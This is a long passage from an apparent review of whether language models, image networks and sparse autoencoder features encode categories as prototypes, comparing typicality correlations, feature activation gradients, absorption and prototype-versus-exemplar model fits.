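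At each model's best layer, AMI was typically about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. So the models group birds with birds and furniture with furniture much better than chance, though far from perfectly. This is only weak evidence about which theory of concepts fits, since robins would be grouped with sparrows whether the concept of a bird were a definition, a prototype, a set of exemplars or a theory.

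The order within a category is more informative. To measure it, Shani and colleagues describe computing the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlating the results with the human ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. These are some of the figures for input embeddings:

| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
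|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The bottom three are decoders, which learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, like the models behind chatbots. BERT learns to fill in missing words and can use the words on both sides of the gap. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. Word2Vec, from 2013, represents each word with one fixed list of numbers, and it did better than every decoder in the study.

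BERT's correlation of 0.38, which Shani and colleagues quote in their main text, comes from input embeddings on the smallest dataset, which has 48 items. With hidden states from the layer that had the best clusters, the correlation on those items fell to −0.12.

These correlations also seem to pool all the items in a dataset, because the significance threshold on the 552-item set is about 0.084, which is the threshold for one correlation over 552 items. Pooling can hide agreement within categories. Suppose a model ranks both birds and furniture by typicality exactly as people do, but the word "furniture" lies further from every piece of furniture than "bird" does from any bird. The most typical piece of furniture then gets a lower similarity than the least typical bird, which lowers the pooled correlation.

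Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress categories aggressively, while people keep detail that efficient compression would discard. Their evidence is a score that adds the information the clusters preserve about individual items to the spread of the items around their cluster's average, where a lower total is better. Clusters derived from the models scored lower than the human categories. But those clusters came from k-means, which chooses clusters to make that spread small in the model's own space. Any other grouping with the same number of clusters will usually have a larger spread. The human categories were therefore likely to do worse on that part of the score, regardless of what the model had learned about birds.

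### The same tests with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might separate out the parts of a hidden state that matter to people. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) therefore repeated both tests with SAE features, using the same items and bare sentence. They used eight open models: GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and five sizes of Gemma 3.

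For each word, they recorded which features were active on any of its tokens. They measured the similarity of two words by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features the words share divided by the number active for at least one of them. If "robin" and "bird" each activate 60 features and share 20, they activate 100 distinct features in total, so the overlap is 20/100, or 0.2.

Features recovered the human categories no better than hidden states did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer's adjusted mutual information (AMI) was 0.43 for hidden states and 0.30 for features. Hidden states also scored higher in four of the other models. In the three largest Gemma models, features scored higher by less than 0.05, but only with the best of six autoencoders for each model. There was no similar choice of versions for hidden states.

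Input embeddings had an AMI between 0.06 and 0.12, much lower than hidden states. Shani and colleagues give an average of about 0.45 for input embeddings in their text, but no score in their detailed table is above 0.29. Recovery of human categories is better established for hidden states, where the two papers differ less.

Bolik and colleagues computed the typicality correlations separately for each category, which avoids the problem with pooling. The correlations scattered around zero for both features and hidden states, across models, layers and types of autoencoder. But feature overlap correlated clearly with the similarity of hidden states at the same layer. So the overlap seems to reflect much of the model's own ordering of the items, which differs from the human ordering, at least by this measure.

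### Whether low correlations count against prototypes

A typical bird such as a robin may resemble a summary of birds even if the hidden state for "robin" doesn't resemble the one for "bird". The hidden state for "bird" may also reflect the word's use in phrases such as "bird flu" and "bird feeder", which don't refer to a particular bird. In an earlier version of their paper, quoted in TechTalks' *Why LLMs don't think like you* (2025), Shani and colleagues concede that similarity to a category's label may depend on different factors from human typicality.

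Category words can lie some way from the average of their members. *Instantiation* (2018) compares the two using word embeddings for categories of named individuals, such as geneticists. Members had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to their category's average, while the category noun had only 0.29. (Part of the difference is automatic, because every member contributes to the average.)

The choice of reference point may not matter much for typicality. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, tried both on a group of language models, most of them built to produce embeddings, and got comparable results. It is also unclear which one Shani and colleagues used. They describe similarity to the category's name in their method section, but the captions of their results tables refer to item-to-centroid similarity, meaning similarity to an average.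 If the captions are right, this objection doesn't apply to their figures, though it still applies to Bolik and colleagues, who compared each item's features with those of the category word.

The overlap measure also ignores how strongly each feature responds, and this weakness matters more for the question of whether features are prototypes. A bird feature with an activation of 9 on "robin" and 5 on "penguin" counts as active on both, so the measure misses any effect of typicality on the strength of its response. The measure also gives the bird feature the same weight as each of the many other features in the set, some of which may respond to spelling, grammar or the position of the word in the sentence.

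The number of tokens also affects the result. Suppose a model splits a bird's name into two tokens that together activate 100 features, of which 20 are among the 60 for "bird". The overlap is 20 ÷ 140, or 0.14, instead of the 0.2 in the earlier example, even though the name shares just as many features with "bird". Adding an adjective to a noun also switches off many of the noun's features, so the sets can change for reasons that have little to do with category membership.

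A representation with a few graded dimensions can preserve typicality if researchers keep the strength of each dimension. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes sparse dimensions learned from people's behaviour, not from a network's hidden states. The dot product of each object with its category's average had a median correlation of 0.55 with typicality norms that included Rosch's. SAE features might not do as well, since human data should agree with other human data. But the result makes sparseness a less likely explanation for the zeros, and a similar test on SAE features, with their strengths kept, would be much more informative than Jaccard overlap.

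Both papers also tested models under unusual conditions. Rosch's students knew which category they were rating for, which matters because people consider a chicken a poor example of a bird but a good example of a farm animal. The sentence "This is a robin." doesn't mention birds, and when a decoder processes "robin", it has seen only "This is a", which doesn't indicate that the category is birds. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, so Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

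Word splitting is a less convincing explanation for the decoders' low scores. Llama's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits each of these items into 2.2 tokens on average, and BERT's into 1.65. An average of fragments may well represent a word's meaning poorly. But Gemma also averages 1.65 tokens, and nearly all its correlations are lower than BERT's. Shani and colleagues found no relation between tokenization and their results.

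### Typicality in other measurements of language models

Typicality could affect what a model writes without showing up in the similarity between two words. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) compares Rosch's 1975 human ratings with the probability that a model assigns to a category word, such as "bird", after text about a particular member. According to Vemuri and colleagues, the larger versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 did best in that study, with correlations of about 0.40.

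*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) takes a similar approach with Italian categories. The researchers took the members of a category that came to people's minds most and least readily, put each into a sentence saying that it is a type of the category, and checked which sentence was more predictable to the model. The models picked the more readily recalled member more often when the gap between the two was larger in people's answers. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose by almost 20 percent from the smallest gaps to the largest, and the average rise across models was around 30 percent. So the models' predictions reflect some of the order within a category, but only where the differences between members are fairly large.

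Hidden states can also match human ratings closely when researchers measure them along a chosen direction. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) placed 360 words on 32 scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each defined by a direction in the model's hidden states. The words' positions correlated highly with people's ratings on the same scales. These ratings measure properties such as softness rather than typicality in a category. Still, a position along one direction is much closer to a feature's activation than to the similarity between two whole hidden states, because it leaves out everything else in the hidden state.

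Human typicality ratings from different studies don't agree perfectly, which limits how closely a model can be expected to match any one set. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) compares Rosch's 1975 ratings, collected in the United States, with ratings published in 2005 from 54 people in the United Kingdom. The average correlation between the younger and older British adults was 0.86, but their correlations with Rosch's ratings were only 0.66 and 0.57. A model trained mostly on recent text could therefore order birds much as people do today and still score around 0.6 against the 1975 data. Word2Vec's 0.35 looks better by that standard, but differences between human ratings can't explain a correlation near zero.

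Even a firmly established zero correlation would not favour either prototype or exemplar theory, since exemplar theorists also expect typical members to resemble the rest of the category. Shani and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not decide between the theories and that their analysis is compatible with alternatives to prototypes.

### Image networks

Early results for images were much more encouraging. For *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) collected 16 new photographs for each of eight categories, including bananas, coffee mugs, pillows and teapots. Thirty people followed instructions from Rosch and Mervis to rate how well each picture fitted their idea of the category. The ratings were very consistent. When the researchers split the raters into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of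 0.92.

Lake and colleagues tested three networks, OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, that had learned to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. Each network had one output unit per category. The banana unit computes a weighted sum, w·x, of the activations in the last hidden layer, as an SAE feature does before its bias and ReLU. The network then converts all 1,000 sums into probabilities, so a picture that also looks like a lemon gets a lower probability of being a banana.

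The probabilities had average correlations with the human ratings of 0.67 for OverFeat, 0.67 for AlexNet and 0.63 for GoogLeNet. The raw sums did about as well, at 0.65, 0.67 and 0.69. A classifier based on simpler, hand-designed measurements of the images reached only 0.28, so not every program that learns from a large set of photographs matches human typicality ratings this closely.

The researchers also built explicit prototypes by averaging the hidden states of 1,300 training photographs for each category, and compared each new picture with the average. The correlation with people's ratings rose steadily from the early layers to the late ones, and at the top layer it was again 0.67 for the two networks they tried. So a weighted sum and a comparison with the average predicted people's ratings equally well. As the earlier formulas suggest, the two methods can rank ordinary inputs in nearly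 the same order, and this result doesn't distinguish them.

People rated yellow, unspotted bananas as more typical, but OverFeat scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly. Lake and colleagues suggest that people compared the pictures with an ideal, as Barsalou found for some categories, and that experience of real bananas, most of which have flaws, may not be enough to produce that ideal. For pillows, people gave higher ratings to rectangular bed pillows, while OverFeat gave higher scores to decorative couch pillows, perhaps because the training photographs contained few bed pillows. All three networks matched human ratings poorly for teapots, with correlations of 0.38, 0.21 and 0.07.

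In a later study, *What is the doggest dog?*, Filus and Domanska (2025) examined 42 image networks of several designs, all trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that Lake and colleagues' networks had also learned from. They developed three methods for finding the members of a category that a network treats as most and least typical. The networks agreed with one another to a significant degree, and the paper reports that the results largely matched human judgements. Agreement across different designs suggests that much of the ordering comes from the photographs or the task rather than the details of a particular network.

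Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, set a harder test and got weaker results. They used existing data in which 30 or more people chose the most and least typical of five pictures from a category. After removing categories with doubtful pictures, they had 785 left. A model had to predict both choices. There are 20 possible pairs, so guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time.

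Inbar and Golan tried 15 combinations, pairing five networks with prototype, exemplar and decision-bound models. The best combined a prototype with the hidden states of a network trained to classify images, and it predicted people's choices correctly 15.3 percent of the time. People's choices varied so much that the other participants' answers predicted an individual's choices only 32.75 percent of the time, so the model got a little over a third of the way from chance to that ceiling. None of the combinations was significantly better than all the others.

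The 15 models did not all make the same predictions. When the researchers generated artificial choices from one model, that model predicted them significantly better than the others did. The decision-bound models were the best at naming a picture's category but not at predicting its typicality, so a network can identify bananas well and still predict poorly which ones people consider good examples.

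### Words and pictures compared with the same ratings

Vemuri and colleagues compared language models and image networks with the same human typicality data and found that the language models generally matched it better. They used 27 categories, including birds, fabrics and kitchen utensils. The language models received the name of each item, and the image networks received photographs of it. The average correlation for language models ranged from 0.09 to 0.43, while no image network exceeded 0.15. AlexNet, which reached 0.67 in Lake and colleagues' study, scored 0.14.

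AlexNet's results differ so much partly because the human data measured different things. Lake's raters saw the same photographs as the networks. Vemuri and colleagues instead used data from 250 people who had 30 seconds to name as many members of a category as they could, and an item's typicality was the share of people who named it. People may name an eagle early because they have read and talked about eagles, and a text model is better placed than an image network to pick up that kind of familiarity.

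The choice of photographs adds noise. In a pilot test on birds with VGG-19, another image network, Vemuri and colleagues drew one random picture of each bird and repeated this 100 times. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.47 and averaged 0.09. Averaging over all the pictures of each bird raised the correlation to 0.24. The researchers also replaced most backgrounds with plain white, which may have lowered the networks' scores because they had not been trained on such images. They suggest that future studies collect human ratings of the same pictures the networks are given, as Lake and colleagues did.

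The categories also differed. Lake's raters compared one banana with another and had little besides colour and shape to judge by. Someone who compares a robin with a penguin can also draw on knowledge that a photograph may not show, such as whether the animal flies. Lake and colleagues also chose pictures that varied as much as possible, which makes them easier to rank. The people in Inbar and Golan's data chose among five pictures from one category and often disagreed, which may explain some of the drop from Lake's results.

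Vemuri and colleagues compared two measures of typicality in CLIP, using the same photographs and human typicality ratings for both. CLIP places pictures and text in a shared space, so a picture of a bird can be compared with either the average bird picture or the word "bird". Similarity to the average picture had a correlation of 0.27 with the human ratings, and similarity to the category's name had a correlation of 0.10. Pictures and words may occupy different parts of CLIP's space, which alone could make the name a poor reference point. Comparing the items' names with the category's name, without pictures, gave a correlation of 0.41.

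The networks in Lake's study also learned from about 1,200 labelled photographs per category, with one unit trained to respond to each category. A sparse autoencoder applied to a language model receives no labels, so a bird feature may cover all birds, only songbirds, or the word "bird" itself. Its activation might follow typicality in the first case and not in the others.

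## What the strength of a single feature tracks

Researchers can rank texts by how strongly they activate a feature. If a bird feature works like a prototype, texts about robins and sparrows should rank near the top, texts about penguins lower down, and texts about bats near the bottom. This tests the prototype account more directly than comparing whole hidden states does. But a feature can respond weakly to penguins for several reasons other than their being atypical birds.

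### Strong and weak activations

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model. They focused on features whose subject a simple program can recognise, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. This let them calculate how likely a token was to be Arabic at each level of the Arabic feature's activation. The weaker the activation, the less specific the feature was to its subject.

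No simple program can recognise every reference to a bridge, though. When Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved on to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model made by the company Anthropic, they used another model as the judge. For each of four features from the middle layer, they drew about 1,000 activations and asked Claude 3 Opus to grade how well the feature's label fitted the text:

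- 3: the label cleanly identifies the text on which the feature is active
- 2: the label fits that text only loosely, or fits other text nearby
- 1: the label is vaguely related, or related only to a more distant part of the passage
- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage

The best known of the four features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, and weaker ones also occur on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. A feature for transit infrastructure responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly to instructions about which holes to use for particular machine parts. For all four features, strong activations fit the label well, and the fit gets worse as activations weaken. The researchers picked features with straightforward labels, so the four are not a representative sample.

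The grades show that activation falls as the text becomes less related to the Golden Gate Bridge. This resembles a typicality gradient, but the bridge is a single object and has no members to rank. Alcatraz, for instance, is related to the bridge but is not an example of it. A fair test of typicality needs a feature for a category, such as birds, and texts that are all about members of that category.

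Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the loss of specificity. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that something is present, or the feature may respond most to central examples and weakly to related ideas. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that is more noticeable at low activations. Features may also interfere with one another when their directions are not exactly at right angles.

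Interference alone could produce much of the ordering. Anthropic reports separate features for Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square close to the bridge feature. Suppose the Alcatraz direction and the bridge feature's input weights both have length 1 and have a cosine similarity of 0.3. A hidden state that extends 10 units along the Alcatraz direction then adds 3 to the bridge feature's weighted sum, even if the text never mentions the bridge.

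### How much the weak activations matter

Strong activations are rare, so a feature can look very different depending on how one samples it. Anthropic's displays draw examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength, which gives a few strong activations as much room as many weak ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the median text that activates the bridge feature is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own rubric. On this view, naming the feature after the bridge describes only its rare, strong activations.

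A commenter replied that activations should be weighted by their strength, because deleting small ones harms the model's predictions less than deleting large ones. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with a strength of 1 on 900 of them and a strength of 20 on the 100 that refer to the bridge. Only 10 percent of the active tokens refer to the bridge, but they supply 2,000 of the 2,900 units of total activation, or 69 percent. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a thesis that reprints the 2023 study, includes a plot weighted this way for the Arabic feature.

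Templeton and colleagues also doubt that very weak activations mean much. They observed that rounding them down to zero can make features more specific without greatly increasing the reconstruction error. Rounding is a sensible way to find out what a feature mainly does, but it is risky in a study of typicality, where the weak and middling activations are the evidence. One suggestion in the LessWrong discussion was to ignore activations below about half of a feature's maximum. If a bird feature activated at 9 on robins and 2 on penguins, this cut-off would turn it into a detector of typical birds.

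### Comparisons with neurons and with chance

A gradient from closely related to loosely related texts may also need no special explanation. If a feature's weights are just the hidden state for one randomly chosen mention of a bridge, texts with more similar hidden states will score higher, so the ranking may well run from bridges to other landmarks. To show that a trained feature does better, researchers need to compare it with a baseline like this.

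Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons, the network's individual units. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each one from some of its activations and used the explanation to predict others. The predictions were significantly better for features, and features also scored higher on the rubric. This is good evidence that features are easier to describe than neurons. But the neurons came from the same trained network, so they are a weaker check than random directions or an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights. If those baselines produced the same gradients, the gradients would be little evidence of what the network had learned.

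Templeton and colleagues found that for 82 percent of features, the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and concluded that features are largely distinct from neurons. But in the LessWrong post's simulation of unrelated features and neurons, the best correlation stayed below 0.02. Features are therefore much more like individual neurons than chance would predict, though they are far from copies.

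### Typicality, confidence, prominence and quantity

A feature's graded activation could measure at least four things. If it measures typicality, it will be lower for a penguin than for a robin even when the text makes clear that both are birds. If it measures the model's confidence that a bird is present, it should be about the same for both once the text has named them, and weak activations should come from unclear cases, such as something fluttering behind a curtain. It could also measure prominence, which is high for a robin that is the subject of a story and low for one on a Christmas card in the background. Finally, it could measure a continuous quantity that varies among birds, such as how small they are.

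These readings predict different results when a researcher changes one thing about a text at a time:

| Change to the text | Typicality | Confidence | Prominence | Smallness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A penguin replaces a robin | Falls | Level | Level | Falls |
| A hummingbird replaces a robin | Falls | Level | Level | Rises |
| The text casts doubt on whether it was a robin | Level | Falls | Level | Level |
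| The robin becomes a passing mention | Level | Level | Falls | Level |

If the experiment uses a decoder, the words that cast doubt must come before "robin" to affect its hidden state. Typical birds also tend to have common names, which the network may recognise more reliably, so confidence could fall as typicality falls. Researchers could match the birds for word frequency and have the model rate how likely each one is to be a bird. If the activation still differed between birds with equal ratings, confidence could not explain the difference.

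The published grades can't distinguish between these readings. Text gets a 2 on the rubric whether it is loosely related to the bridge or merely near a mention of it. Templeton and colleagues also tested the bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it had the highest average activation of any feature each time. But that sentence names the bridge, identifies it unambiguously and is about little else, so one would expect a strong response on almost any reading.

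In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) adopt something close to the confidence reading. They treat an activation as the strength of the evidence for a concept, and infer that a general feature should usually be at least as active as a more specific one, because any evidence for a tennis serve is also evidence for tennis.

Something can be typical of a category but not of the broader category that contains it. An emperor penguin, for example, is an excellent example of a penguin but a poor example of a bird. If activations measure confidence, the bird feature should be at least as active as the penguin feature on a text about an emperor penguin, because every penguin is a bird. If they measure typicality, the bird feature could easily be less active. The comparison is rough because the two features may have different scales,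 but it doesn't require human ratings.

### Features that miss clear members

Sorting the texts that activate a bird feature cannot reveal the birds it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. They gave a language model 15 short passages that activated a feature, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and asked for ten new passages like them. The feature's score was the share of the new passages that activated it.

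They applied the test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The model that wrote the passages did not cause these failures, since people who compared 62 of the missed passages with the originals rated 79 percent indistinguishable from them, against 83 percent for passages that did activate the feature.

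About 6 percent of these features miss half or more of the texts they seem to be about. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79 percent of the features in autoencoders of this size, which were too rarely active or didn't respond to shortened passages. The test also provides little evidence about atypical members of a category. If a feature's strongest examples all concern robins and sparrows, the new passages will too, and the feature could get a perfect score without responding to passages about penguins.

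One known cause of missed members is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature that stays inactive on algebra because an algebra feature is active instead. The penalty on activations encourages absorption because one specific feature can require less total activation than a general and a specific feature together. Suppose the hidden state for "robin" is the sum of a bird direction and a robin direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. A bird feature and a robin feature can reproduce it with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reproduce it with an activation of 1.41.

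The bird feature then has to be inactive on robins. A negative weight on the robin direction can reduce its weighted sum to 1 − 1 = 0 for a robin, while leaving it at 1 for a bird that has no feature of its own.

Absorption could even reverse the order that prototype theory predicts. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the larger an autoencoder must be to have a feature for it. As autoencoders get larger, they are therefore likely to gain a robin feature before a cassowary feature. In an autoencoder with only the robin feature, the bird feature might be active on cassowaries but not on robins. Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the general feature weakens gradually as the specific one strengthens. They found that both forms systematically interfered with the relations between general and specific features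 in autoencoders trained on image networks.

Larger autoencoders don't solve the problem. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity declined as autoencoders got wider. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. Some features in the larger ones captured information that the smaller ones missed, and others were finer versions of features the smaller ones already had. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of size is subjective.

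Competition between features can also switch a feature off in a TopK autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference. A researcher who finds a bird feature inactive on robins should therefore check which other features are active and what the bird feature's score was before any cut-off. If a robin feature is active and the bird feature's score is low only when the robin direction is present, absorption is a better explanation than atypicality.

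### Days, colours and years

Some of what networks represent varies continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B for words that differ mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week. The days lay around a loop, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. The paper calls these curves and surfaces manifolds. When the researchers gradually moved a hidden state from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the positions in between.

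In five types of autoencoder trained on the same layer, features tended to divide each manifold into overlapping stretches. Each feature was most active at one place on the curve and less active on either side. Years were more complicated, because some features carried information about the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so peaked every ten years.

A ReLU feature can produce such a peak. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and a Wednesday feature has a bias of −0.5 and a weight vector of length 1 pointing at Wednesday. Its activation is 0.5 on Wednesday, 0.12 on Tuesday and Thursday, and 0 on the other days. The usual tendency of linear units to respond more strongly to extremes has no effect, because all the days are the same distance from the centre.

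This feature responds to Tuesday and Thursday only because they are next to Wednesday on the circle. Someone who saw only this feature might mistake it for a prototype of Wednesday, with Tuesday and Thursday as poor examples. Three features with directions 120 degrees apart could reproduce the circle exactly, with nearly every point activating all three. The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues studied fell between these extremes and spread each manifold over more features than its shape required.

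They also point out that several different arrangements of features can cover the same manifold equally well, so two training runs may divide it in different places. This suggests a test for colours, since people find some reds to be better examples than others. If the features of many separately trained autoencoders peaked at the same red, and people called it the best red, the peak would seem to come from something in the network. If the peaks moved from run to run, each apparent prototype would be a product of the autoencoder.

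Features that share a manifold can be hard to recognise as a group, because their directions need not be similar. Bhalla and colleagues had more success by looking at which features are active together. When features divide a curve into nearly separate stretches, neighbouring features are active together less often than chance would predict. A researcher who finds a graded feature can look for other features on the same manifold before calling it a prototype.

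### The odd-number argument

Even if a bird feature covered every bird and followed typicality ratings perfectly, that would not show that the network represents birds with a prototype. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) repeated Rosch's 1973 experiments with sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables, and with four categories that seem to have definitions: odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. People rated some members of every category, even odd numbers, as better examples than others, and they confirmed membership faster for the better examples.

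In a third experiment, the researchers asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The participants judged categories such as odd numbers to be well defined, but then still gave them graded ratings. A whole number is odd if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, and 447 meets that condition as fully as 7 does. Graded ratings alone therefore don't show that a concept is a prototype.

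Armstrong and colleagues suggest a dual theory, which separates a concept from the procedure that people use to identify its members. A person might know exactly what makes a number odd but still recognise 7 faster than less familiar odd numbers. Graded ratings would then be evidence about the identification procedure, but would not settle what the concept itself is like. They also argue that lists of properties are too impoverished to describe mental categories, so they are not defending definitions in general.

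The same caution applies to a network. A feature for odd numbers might respond more strongly to 7 than to 447 while the model uses other features and later layers to classify both correctly by their last digit. Which inputs activate a feature can be better evidence than how strongly they activate it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on the names of functions that perform addition. It responds to a function called "bar" when the code defines it to add two numbers, and also when "bar" calls another function that adds, but not when it multiplies. That pattern would look more like following a definition than matching typical appearances, even if the strength of the response varied.

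A concept may also have a definition even if a measurement shows no sign of the definition's parts. Laurence and Margolis describe a study by Kintsch in which people listened for a particular speech sound in sentences, which takes longer just after a difficult word. On many accounts "convince" means "cause to believe", so it should be harder to process than "believe", but it caused no extra delay. Laurence and Margolis reply that people may process a definition as a single chunk, or may store its parts as links to other concepts, as on the inferential model. So the lack of parts in a feature's activation isn't evidence against a definition either.

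The odd-number argument shows that graded responses don't prove that a concept is a prototype. Prototype theorists can reasonably reply that it doesn't supply a definition of a fruit or a game, and that where nobody can find a definition, a prototype may still be the best explanation. This reply is perhaps stronger for features than for people, because a feature's activation is itself part of a procedure for identifying things, and a gradient is relevant evidence about that procedure.

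It is also possible that people don't treat odd numbers as a well-defined category. The psychologist Gary Lupyan reports in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) that educated adults routinely make mistakes about such categories. Some call 798 an odd number, and many reject triangles whose sides all have different lengths. A sizeable minority believe 400 is more even than 798. According to UW-Madison's *Even or odd*, almost all adults, including the participants, know that only the last digit matters. The mistakes occurred even without time pressure, so haste can't fully explain them.

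Lupyan's results make it harder to dismiss graded ratings as a side effect of identification, since the gradation seems to affect which numbers people put in the category. A defender of the dual theory can still say that people who call 798 odd have the right concept but misapply it, perhaps because two of its three digits are odd.

Researchers could look for the same connection in a language model by recording an even-number feature's activation on thousands of numbers and asking the model whether each one is even. If the feature were weaker on 798 than on 400 and the model made more mistakes on numbers like 798, the gradation would probably be part of how the model sorts numbers. If the activations varied just as much but the answers were always right, the model's sorting would depend on something the gradation doesn't reveal.

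## Fitting prototype and exemplar models to category judgements

Psychologists usually decide between prototype and exemplar models by fitting both to the same choices. Each model has adjustable numbers, such as the sensitivity c and a weight for each dimension of the space. A program searches for the values that bring each model's predictions closest to the choices people made, and the researcher then checks which model came closer.

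A model fits category judgements well when its probabilities match how often people give each answer. Suppose 40 out of 50 people call a blurry picture a bird and 10 call it an airplane. A model that assigns "bird" a probability of 0.8 fits these answers better than one that assigns it 0.99. A common measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood, averaged here as −ln(p) over all the answers, where p is the probability the model assigned to each answer. Lower values mean a better fit, and the first model scores 0.50 while the second scores 0.93. Extra parameters make a close fit easier, so researchers either penalise a model for each parameter or test it on judgements left out of the fitting.

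This method has two uses with neural networks. Some researchers take a network's hidden states as the space and predict people's choices, so the fitted model describes people. Others give the network the sorting task and fit the models to its answers, which gives more direct evidence of how the network categorises.

### People's choices in a network's space

The largest study of the first kind is *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020). In it, 2,570 people sorted small, blurry photographs into ten categories, including birds, cats, trucks and ships. They made 511,400 choices on 10,000 photographs, or about 50 for each.

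They described the photographs in five ways: by their raw pixels, by a hand-designed summary of edges, and by the hidden states of three networks. AlexNet and DenseNet had learned to classify labelled photographs, and BiGAN had learned, without labels, to generate images.

Battleday and colleagues compared three prototype models with two exemplar models in each space. The simplest prototype model weights every dimension equally, the next has an adjustable weight for each dimension, and the most flexible has a separate set of weights for each category. Both exemplar models make about 1,000 comparisons per category, one for each member, but only one of them has adjustable weights.

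The choice of space mattered much more than the choice of model. Every model predicted people's choices best with hidden states from AlexNet or DenseNet. Within each of the five spaces, the two adjustable prototype models did about as well as the better exemplar model, and penalising extra parameters changed the results little. The prototype models' performance was surprising because exemplar models had usually predicted choices better in laboratory experiments with simple shapes.

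The comparison also included the classifiers' own output probabilities. On photographs that nearly everyone labelled the same way, DenseNet's probabilities predicted people's answers about as well as the psychological models did. On ambiguous photographs, the best psychological models did better. These models also predicted people's second most common answer more often, with the best prototype model 3 percent ahead of the network and 2 percent ahead of the exemplar model.

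The group's earlier reports found similar results, though their emphasis varies. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) used over 300,000 choices and found that the models that came close to the reliability of human judgements included both prototype and exemplar models. A preprint of the main study, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), said that simple prototype models "outperform" exemplar models. The published version says only that they can perform comparably.

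### Why a good space narrows the gap

Adding a dimension can correct a prototype model's errors. In the earlier spoon example, small metal spoons were at (0, 3), large wooden ones at (3, 0), and their average at (1.5, 1.5). A medium-sized, half-metal knife would also be at (1.5, 1.5), so a prototype model would rate it a perfect spoon. Now suppose a network has learned a third number that is 10 for utensils with a bowl and 0 for those without one. The average spoon is then at (1.5, 1.5, 10), which is 2.1 units from each real spoon and 10 units from the knife. The prototype model now rejects the knife, as the exemplar model does.

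Battleday and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. When categories were complicated and had few dimensions, the advantage of exemplar models grew with the number of training examples. With many dimensions and many examples, the two kinds of model did equally well. A prototype model with shared weights can draw only flat boundaries, but a space with hundreds of dimensions has many more places to put one.

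The shape of the categories also affects whether people's choices can distinguish the two models. Battleday and colleagues square the difference on each dimension, which makes similarity Gaussian. If a category's many members form a single bell-shaped cloud, their Gaussian similarities add up to another bell-shaped curve, centred on the category's average. An exemplar model then ranks items by their weighted distance from the average, just as a prototype model with suitable weights does. For such categories, even unlimited data on people's choices might not reveal whether they use a prototype or exemplars.

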